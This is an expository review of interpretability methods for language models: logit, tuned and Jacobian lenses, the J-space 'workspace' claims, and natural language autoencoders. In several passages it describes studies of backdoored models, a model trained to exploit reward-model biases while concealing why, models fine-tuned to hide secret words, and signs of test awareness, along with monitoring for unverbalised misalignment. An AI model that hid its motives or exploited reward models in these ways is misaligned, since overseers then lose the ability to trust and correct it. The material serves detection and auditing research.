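Training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}})$, which measures how far the lens's token probabilities are from the model's final ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) initialises each matrix to the identity, so training begins from the logit lens.

A tuned lens is in effect a linear probe whose label is the model's own next-token distribution. Like any probe, it can use whatever in the activation correlates with its label. The lens shows "red" from 38% of the depth onwards in the Mars example. "Mars" and similar intermediate words appear at some layers, but they rank below predictions of the output. The lens just shows the next letter when the input is the letters of a protein sequence.

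Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's trained matrix barely differs from the identity. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes from the bias $b_l$, which is the same for every input. An early readout can therefore look more plausible without containing any more information about the text.

Of the three lenses, the tuned lens best predicts the model's output at every depth, so it is useful for measuring how early the output becomes predictable. It is a poor choice for finding the model's intermediate steps.

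### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the trained translation with a measured one. Suppose that we change the residual stream at layer $l$ and token $t$ by a small vector $\delta$. This shifts the final vector at that token and at every later token $t'$. For small changes the shift is approximately linear:

$$\Delta r_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial r_{L,t'}}{\partial r_{l,t}}\,\delta.$$

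The matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. It differs from one text to the next, because the later blocks are non-linear. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial r_{L,t'}}{\partial r_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(r_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l r_l)).$$

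Setting $J_l = I$ gives the logit lens. The rows of $W_U J_l$, one for each token in the vocabulary, are called J-lens vectors. Each points in the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to a single prompt.

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per dimension of the stream for each prompt, but is only needed once per model. Reading an activation then takes one matrix multiplication. In Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on just 10 prompts found intermediate words better than the other two lenses. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the published code skips the first 16 tokens of each prompt, whose statistics are unusual.

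#### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, which the unembedding uses as the logits for "nine" and "the". One block remains, and it adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(2r_2)$ to the first coordinate, where $r_2$ is the second. An activation of $(0.5, 2)$ becomes $(4.5, 2)$, and the model predicts "nine". The logit lens, applied before that block, compares 0.5 with 2 and gives "the".

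The Jacobian of the remaining block is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ if } r_2 > 0, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ if } r_2 < 0.$$

An averaged lens can miss a concept that the network rarely uses. If $r_2$ is positive at half of the positions in the corpus, the top-right entry of the average is 1, and the J-lens maps the activation to $(2.5, 2)$ and correctly shows "nine". If $r_2$ is positive at only a tenth of the positions, the entry is 0.2, the result is $(0.9, 2)$ and the lens shows "the" instead.

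The average in this example also differs from the Jacobian at every position. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) raises the general problem that calculus justifies using a Jacobian near the point where one computes it, but an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any of them. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite a partial answer from Ostrow and colleagues, who found that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. The average is a fair summary for such directions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest Jacobians link nearby tokens or involve a few particular positions. It treats the rest as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

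#### How the lenses compare

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output, such as the planned rhyme of a couplet. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and found almost none of the words in the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

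The J-lens is also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so a test that scores lenses by how highly they rank the model's answer will give it a low score. That score is little evidence of whether the J-lens finds intermediate steps.

The logit lens also shows much of what the J-lens shows. In Sonnet 4.5 the two converge from about 62% of the depth, and Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice. The two lenses agree less well in some other models. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) scored individual tokens in two open models with both lenses, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.32 to 0.60. In one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the logit lens's average score was flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so its peak gave no information about depth. The logit lens is a sensible first step because it needs no fitting, but a blank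 or flat result from it means little in the first half of a network.

### From "nine" to "seven"

In the best-known demonstration of the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the activations at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". The earlier readable layers show "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers show "nine", the value of 3², and then "seven", the answer, with "answer" and "equals" nearby. In the last few layers, "edly", the next token of the sentence, replaces these words, and the output contains no arithmetic.

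The logit lens also shows "nine" and then "seven" on this prompt. Only the J-lens shows "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers before them.

The result holds up over many trials. The target almost never ranked first in the readout when the prompt didn't mention it, but naming it with no instruction to think about it worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it. The model does more than repeat its prompt, since "nine" appears nowhere in "3² − 2", but it is less clear how much the instruction itself contributes.

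A longer calculation gives better evidence that the order in which words appear reflects the order of the computation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 shows 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. The team also copied activations between runs, a test that does not use the lens, and found that the same depths mattered.

### Three bands of layers

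Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5's layers into three bands, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. In the sensory band, about the first third of the layers, the J-lens shows little that anyone can interpret. In the workspace band, from about 38% to 92% of the depth, it shows abstract content, such as the topic of a passage or a step in a calculation. In the motor band, the last few layers, it shows the next token.

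They first saw the bands when they compared the geometry of the J-lens vectors at different layers, which fell into three blocks. Four measurements then located the boundaries:

| Measurement | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top-ranked token is the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the token scores | Near zero | Higher | Falls |
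| How long the top token persists across neighbouring positions, compared with shuffled positions | Near chance | Rises sharply and peaks | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

Excess kurtosis measures how far a distribution's extremes stand out:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3.$$

This measure is zero for a normal distribution, so random scores would tend to give a value near zero. It is large when a few tokens score far above all the others. The persistence measure separates the middle band from the last one, because the topic of a passage stays the same from one token to the next while the predicted next token keeps changing.

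The boundaries are approximate. The team sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 percentage points of depth apart, and notes that this sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual, and the middle band contains further blocks.

### Whether the early layers are empty

All four measurements use the J-lens, so the first band could be a fault of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open. The last row of the table is a reason to suspect the lens. If the J-lens vectors for the whole vocabulary occupy only a few dimensions, the lens misses almost everything else in the activation, and it would give poor readouts whether or not the layer contained anything worth reading.

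*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives more direct evidence. Computing $J_l$ means passing derivatives backwards through every later block, and errors can build up, especially for the earliest layers. The R-lens changes only how some components pass the derivatives back. For example, it treats the denominator in each normalisation as a constant.

In open models, this made some words readable at much earlier layers. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, and the J-lens only from layer 14. For the sport Michael Jordan plays, the R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. At the token "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. The smallest models showed no improvement.

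These early words also affect the answer. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate word from the first half of the layers usually lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens's direction did. Two of the smaller models were exceptions.

"Sushi" and "Japan" are so closely associated that the link may exist almost from the embedding onwards, so a readout at layer 2 is not evidence of reasoning there. That readout does show that a blank J-lens readout is only weak evidence that a layer is empty. The number of bands also depends on the lens. In Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens vectors fall into four or five bands and the R-lens vectors into two or three.

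#### Ambiguous inputs

Gurnee and colleagues have a partial reply, from an experiment whose main measurement does not use a lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved along the line from pure B to pure A:

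$$s_l(\alpha) = \frac{\left(r_l(\alpha) - r_l(0)\right)^\top \left(r_l(1) - r_l(0)\right)}{\|r_l(1) - r_l(0)\|^2}.$$

This share is always 0 at $\alpha = 0$ and 1 at $\alpha = 1$. In the early layers, it rises roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stays near 0 until $\alpha$ reaches a threshold, then jumps to near 1, as if the model represented only one country at a time.

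The switch begins where the lens-based measurements place the start of the middle band. A fault in the lens can't explain that, so something in the model does change at this depth. The earlier layers still have some readable content, since the J-lens itself began to show the name of an unambiguous country after only a few layers. They seem to lack a firm choice between interpretations.

### Several Jacobians per layer

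In November 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey published a variant called the J++-lens, which addresses the averaging. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes an average Jacobian $J_{l,i}$ for each cluster. It then combines the eight with a separate weight for each:

$$J_l^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{l,i}\, J_{l,i}.$$

The weights come from questions with a known intermediate step. For example, the intermediate step in "How many chambers are there in the organ that pumps blood?" is "heart", so the lens should show that word. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The method also treats derivatives as the R-lens does.

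In the worked example above, the lens missed "nine" when $r_2$ was positive at only a tenth of the positions. If those positions form their own cluster, that cluster's Jacobian has a top-right entry of 2. Giving this cluster a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0 maps the activation to $(4.5, 2)$, which is exactly the model's final vector. But the clusters are used only during fitting. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it cannot adapt to the input text.

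Using labelled questions brings back only a little of the risk of a trained lens, because the J++-lens fits eight numbers per layer, whereas a tuned lens for a model with 4,096 dimensions fits almost 17 million.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lenses on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They trained several into a 4-billion-parameter model, computed how its weights had changed and decoded the changes with each lens. The J++-lens ranked words that named the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. The J-lens promoted the same unrelated tokens at many layers. When the team decoded differences in activations instead, both Jacobian lenses gave mixed results, so the improvement on weight changes may not carry over to reading a layer's activations. They trained each backdoored model only once and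 treated differences of a few ranks as ties.

### Swapping one word for another

A word can appear in a readout without playing any part in what the model does next. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the model. Let $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ contain the J-lens vectors of the original word and its replacement. The activation's coordinates along them are $c = V^\dagger r$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swap is

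$$r' = r + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. If "soccer" has a coordinate of 5 and "rugby" of 1, they become 1 and 5. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays as it was.

In the first test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The replacement was always a word outside the model's ten most likely answers. After the swap, that word reached the top five in 88% of trials.

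That figure mostly confirms that the lens works as designed, because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that makes a word more likely. The team therefore built a second set of concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they prompted the model with "Tell me about [concept]", recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part made of up to 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They swapped along each part separately, scaling all changes to the same size.

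A second test used two-step questions. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model outputs 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the output to 6. The swapped word is not the model's output, so the result does not follow from the definition of the lens. For this test, the team computed each concept's vector from prompts that imply the concept without naming it.

| Swapped component | Naming an item: replacement in the top five | Two-step question: matching answer comes first |
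|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector made of J-lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

A small part of each vector has most of the effect. The "spider" vector could contain a little of "8", but swapping the intermediate word takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this.

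Gurnee and colleagues take the bottom row to mean that the remainder works by recreating the concept among the J-lens vectors at later layers. Alternatively, "spider" may outweigh the "ant" in the remainder, because holding the coordinates at their original values keeps "spider" present at every layer.

How well a swap works also depends on the kind of concept. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the same swap had to work across different questions, such as those about a country's capital and its language. The swap put the right answer first in 76 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word had barely appeared in the lens.

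#### The share of variance

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors. There are more tokens than dimensions, so almost any activation could be built from enough of these vectors. The definition therefore needs a limit on their number, usually 25, though the team calls the exact choice somewhat arbitrary. Within that limit, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

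Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity. But the figure measures only how well a short list of single tokens can rebuild an activation, and it would change with a different vocabulary or length limit.

### Concepts without a token of their own

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only identify concepts with single-token names. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", "blackmail" as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words the reader has to combine. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one fact or to three. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise.

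To cover longer words, they built a template lens for about 12,700 words. For each word $w$ they had Claude write passages that end just before $w$ would naturally appear, and averaged the activations at the last token to get $\mu_w$. The direction for the word is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages. This is almost the regularised discriminant from the earlier section on fitting probes.

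A result called Stein's lemma explains why such a probe might resemble the J-lens. If $x$ is Gaussian and $g$ is smooth, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)].$$

Let $g(x)$ be the probability that $w$ comes next after activation $x$. The left side is then the average effect of the activation on outputting $w$, which is roughly what the J-lens measures. The right side equals $P(w)\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$, the template direction up to scale. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the J-lens direction only resembles the template direction.

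On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens found intermediate words less often the more tokens they had, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The template lens also worked for swaps. When it was used to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* was "German". But in early layers the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate word, as the tuned lens does, and it needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word.

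The team's oracle lens produces short phrases. On an email from a blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed only "black", while one of the oracle lens's phrases was "expose his affair and". The oracle lens requires training two extra models. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in free text, also need trained models.

### The workspace interpretation

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a role in a language model similar to that of the shared workspace in global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

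In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's leading proponents, accept much of the parallel but list several differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, and either entirely or not at all. In their first draft, they wrote that nobody had shown this for the J-space and proposed testing it with inputs of graded strength. They later noted that the ambiguous-input experiment suggests the J-space does behave this way. They also thought 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot, given that human working memory holds three or four items. In further tests with lists of unrelated words, only one or two of the words appeared at any one layer, and about six across the middle band.

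Brains may also have neurons dedicated to the workspace, whereas the J-space shares its dimensions with everything else in the stream. Feedback loops sustain the brain's workspace, but a transformer has none within a single pass. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the same point about several theories of consciousness that require such loops. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers what the lens found significant whether or not the analogy holds. The review says the hypothesis made some useful predictions, but that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the fact.

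The lens can miss information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, yet almost no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the J-lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the line's length, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

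A concept can also appear in the readout without affecting the model's output. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

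## Describing an earlier layer's activation in sentences

Some methods have a language model describe an activation in prose, whereas a lens lists single tokens. The most developed of these methods is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which researchers at Anthropic published in May 2026. An NLA usually describes activations from a single layer, and the choice of layer can determine whether its description includes what an analyst is looking for.

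### Earlier methods

These methods insert an activation into a language model while it reads a prompt. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a prompt designed to elicit a description of the activation and requires no special training. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the model to answer questions about activations. Its training data pair activations with questions whose answers the researchers already know, for example because they used a system prompt to instruct the model to talk about quantum mechanics. Activation oracles, by Karvonen and colleagues, add a preliminary stage in which the model learns to reproduce the text that led up to an activation.

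Training the describing model makes a large difference. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compared the methods on factual questions about short texts. The describing model received only an activation from Llama-3.1-8B. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the correct answer, Patchscopes, which uses no training, scored −0.32, while the trained methods, activation oracles and LatentQA, scored 0.40 and 0.41.

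Both trained methods need questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn. Their answers may also be guesses based on the question. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian may answer yes just because the question makes that plausible.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) score a description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it, so they don't need known answers.

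The verbalizer is a full copy of the model under study (the target). Its prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation $h$, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then generates a description $z$ of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's first $l$ layers, where $l$ is the layer that $h$ came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate $\hat{h}$.

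If both vectors have length 1, the squared error depends only on the angle between them, and the reward is its negative:

$$r = -\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 = -2\left(1 - \cos(h, \hat{h})\right).$$

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that this reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles and −4 for the opposite direction. The reward is −0.1 for a description that leads to a cosine of 0.95 and −0.2 for one that leads to 0.90.

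Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the frozen target on ordinary text and record a batch of activations at layer $l$.
2. Sample several descriptions of each activation from the verbalizer, and run the reconstructor on each.
3. Update the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with higher rewards become more likely.
4. Update the reconstructor by ordinary regression, so that its output moves closer to $h$.

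The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because a text is a series of discrete choices, and gradients can't pass back through them.

Starting with two untrained copies of the target works badly because the verbalizer has never received a layer-$l$ activation as an embedding and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first use supervised training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of each text. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this initial style. In early experiments without this supervised training, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

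The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The warm start gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The same figure can correspond to different angles. If the activations point in all directions, so that $\bar{h}$ is near zero, an FVE of 0.7 means an average cosine of 0.85. If they share a common direction and $\bar{h}$ has length 0.8, the denominator is 0.36 and the same FVE means an average cosine of about 0.95. One should therefore be careful when comparing FVE between layers.

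### The auditing game

The best test of whether the descriptions are useful is an auditing game, in which an investigator has to find out why a model behaves oddly. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason.

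An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. The agent won if it established in its report that the model had knowledge of these reward-model biases and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the agent won in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without the NLA, it won in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias.

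Most attempts still failed. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one in ten finds the motive is 72% to 80% with the NLA and at most 26% without it, but someone would have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of them it found.

A bigger caveat is that this NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from NLAs trained at the usual two-thirds of the depth often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would have no such hint about which layer to read.

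The verbalizer began as a copy of the trained model, so its weights already contained the fictional paper. It could have read only "chocolate" from the activation and filled in the rest from its weights. But a later-layer verbalizer with the same starting weights did not make the connection, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### How the layer matters

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give more direct evidence that reading a single layer misses information. They trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, about two-thirds of the way through its 36 layers, and applied it to 20 versions of the model, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. For six of the words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), the descriptions revealed the secret more reliably when the verbalizer received an activation from an earlier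 layer, even though it was trained only on layer 24. The researchers also added a concept to the residual stream at layer 12, and the verbalizer detected it better from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

Their solution was to give the verbalizer 28 activations at once, from layers 8 to 35 at the same token. The reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, because rebuilding other layers as well brought no clear benefit. The multilayer version did better on the six secret words and on the concepts added at layer 12, and about as well or better on the other tests. The six words are a favourable sample, because they are the ones for which earlier layers had already worked better.

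*Universal Activation Verbalizer* seems to reach a different conclusion. Its method trains an adapter for each layer to convert an activation into a series of vectors that a separate language model can take as input. In tests on layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B, which also has 36 layers, results were best around the middle-to-late layers. Because every layer had its own adapter, unfamiliarity with the early layers can't explain their weaker results.

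The two findings are mostly compatible because they concern different kinds of information. The second study looked at the topic, facts and general sense of texts of up to 64 tokens. Attention brings such information into a single token's vector gradually, so later layers should do better. A secret word learned in fine-tuning could instead be prominent early and fade later, perhaps because the model was trained not to say it, though neither study tests that explanation. Also, the layer that is best on average can still be the wrong one for six words out of 20.

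Neither study shows whether an NLA trained from the start on an early layer would beat one trained at layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing varied the layer fed to an existing verbalizer, while the other study trained on each layer but used a different method and different tasks. Two-thirds of the depth remains a reasonable default for someone limited to one single-layer NLA, but finding nothing there is little evidence about the earlier layers.

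The layer also matters when researchers use an NLA to intervene. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the original activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

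### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean history, cited a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They read the descriptions for recurring themes and check important findings by other methods.

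Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove the errors through training. For the last 50 of 550 rounds, they had another language model judge each description's accuracy and added its score to the reward. The share of correct claims rose substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. The judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's internal state, because it can't check them. Those claims often matter most to an auditor, and this training gives no direct reason to trust them more.

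Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the objective. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "Paris" and "Rome" in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstruction error stays the same, although every statement about either city is now wrong. Only the warm start and the penalty on changes of style keep the words tied to their usual meanings.

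Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information doesn't depend on odd wording. But these tests would miss a code that consistently swapped Paris and Rome, because the swap would survive translation. Better evidence against a hidden code is that the descriptions' accuracy on tests with known answers rose over the course of training in all three Claude models examined, though sometimes only by a few percentage points.

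Such tests are not available for a model's beliefs. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The measure also fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. They are right that these results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested, but the results do support using the measure to compare one test with another, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend.

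### Text inversion

An activation usually identifies the text before it, so a verbalizer could reconstruct that text and describe it as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. The description might be accurate and still reveal nothing about what the target model computed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed NLA descriptions quoting sentences from the context, but argue that complete inversion is impossible because their training texts are longer than the descriptions. But partial inversion may be enough to earn a good reward. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. It also copied longer runs of the text word for word, averaging 11.2 tokens compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA.

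Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence against inversion as a full explanation in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal each of the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave all the copies the same prompts, none containing these words, and described the copies' activations using the original models' verbalizers without further training. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions included the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would have produced the same description for all three copies.

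Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations to make vectors that no text had produced, as in the analogy king − man + woman, where the expected answer is "queen". Descriptions of the combined vectors included the expected word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never included the subtracted word. These experiments show that descriptions can reflect the activation itself, but a particular description may still be mostly a paraphrase of the text.

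### Longer training

In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved sharply over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and added concepts for most of the remaining 400 rounds. They got worse at naming a plausible method behind the model's answers to math problems and at indicating when a book was written, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Scores for identifying a blogger's age, and whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, then stayed roughly flat.

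A flat score may mean that the layer contains no more of the information, but a falling score is harder to explain this way because the verbalizer had previously reported the information. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces details that contribute little to reconstruction with ones that contribute more, such as quotations. The FVE is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. It makes more sense to save several versions during training and compare them on tasks like the intended audit.

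### Cost

Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. Using one also takes a lot of compute. The publicly released verbalizers generate about 130 tokens per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 1.3 million tokens. Anthropic's own NLAs generate about 500 tokens per activation.

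Torrielli and colleagues found that an auditor can skip most positions. They ranked positions by their place in the conversation, such as the user's message or the formatting tokens before the reply. On three of four datasets, describing only the top 5% of positions produced a description of the threat about 96% as often as describing all of them. This cuts the output for the same transcript to 65,000 tokens. The ranking came from labelled transcripts of the same kind, in which the threat was always in a particular part of the conversation, so it may work less well on an unfamiliar problem.

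Averaging activations over a window of tokens also reduces the number that need to be described. Bazzani and Mossing found that recovery of secret words fell steadily as the window grew, because the words showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. Averaging helped reveal when the model had made something up, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage.

Reusing an NLA avoids training another. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that existing NLAs reconstructed the activations of lightly fine-tuned models nearly as well as those of the original models, except for the largest model.

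### Use in monitoring

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.6, they helped explain why early versions sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The user's supposed native language appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it. This led the team to find training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

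*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) lists monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words as a current priority of Anthropic's interpretability team. The concern is that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models learn to do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

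## Extracting features from an earlier layer without labels

Some methods for extracting features need only a table of activations from one layer. They don't need labels, as probes do, or a language model, as lenses and natural language autoencoders do, so they also work on networks that process images or scientific data. The analyst uses them to search the table for directions or groups that recur, then works out what these stand for.

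### Principal components and nearest neighbours

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. One subtracts the mean activation from every vector and computes the covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along its component. The first component, PC1, accounts for a share

$$w_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

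of the total variance. The calculation is cheap, but in the middle of a language model the result can be disappointing. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured $w_1$ throughout Pythia-160M, a model with 12 blocks. It was 5% at the embedding, about 93% after the fourth block and 45% after the eleventh. With random weights it stayed near 5% everywhere.

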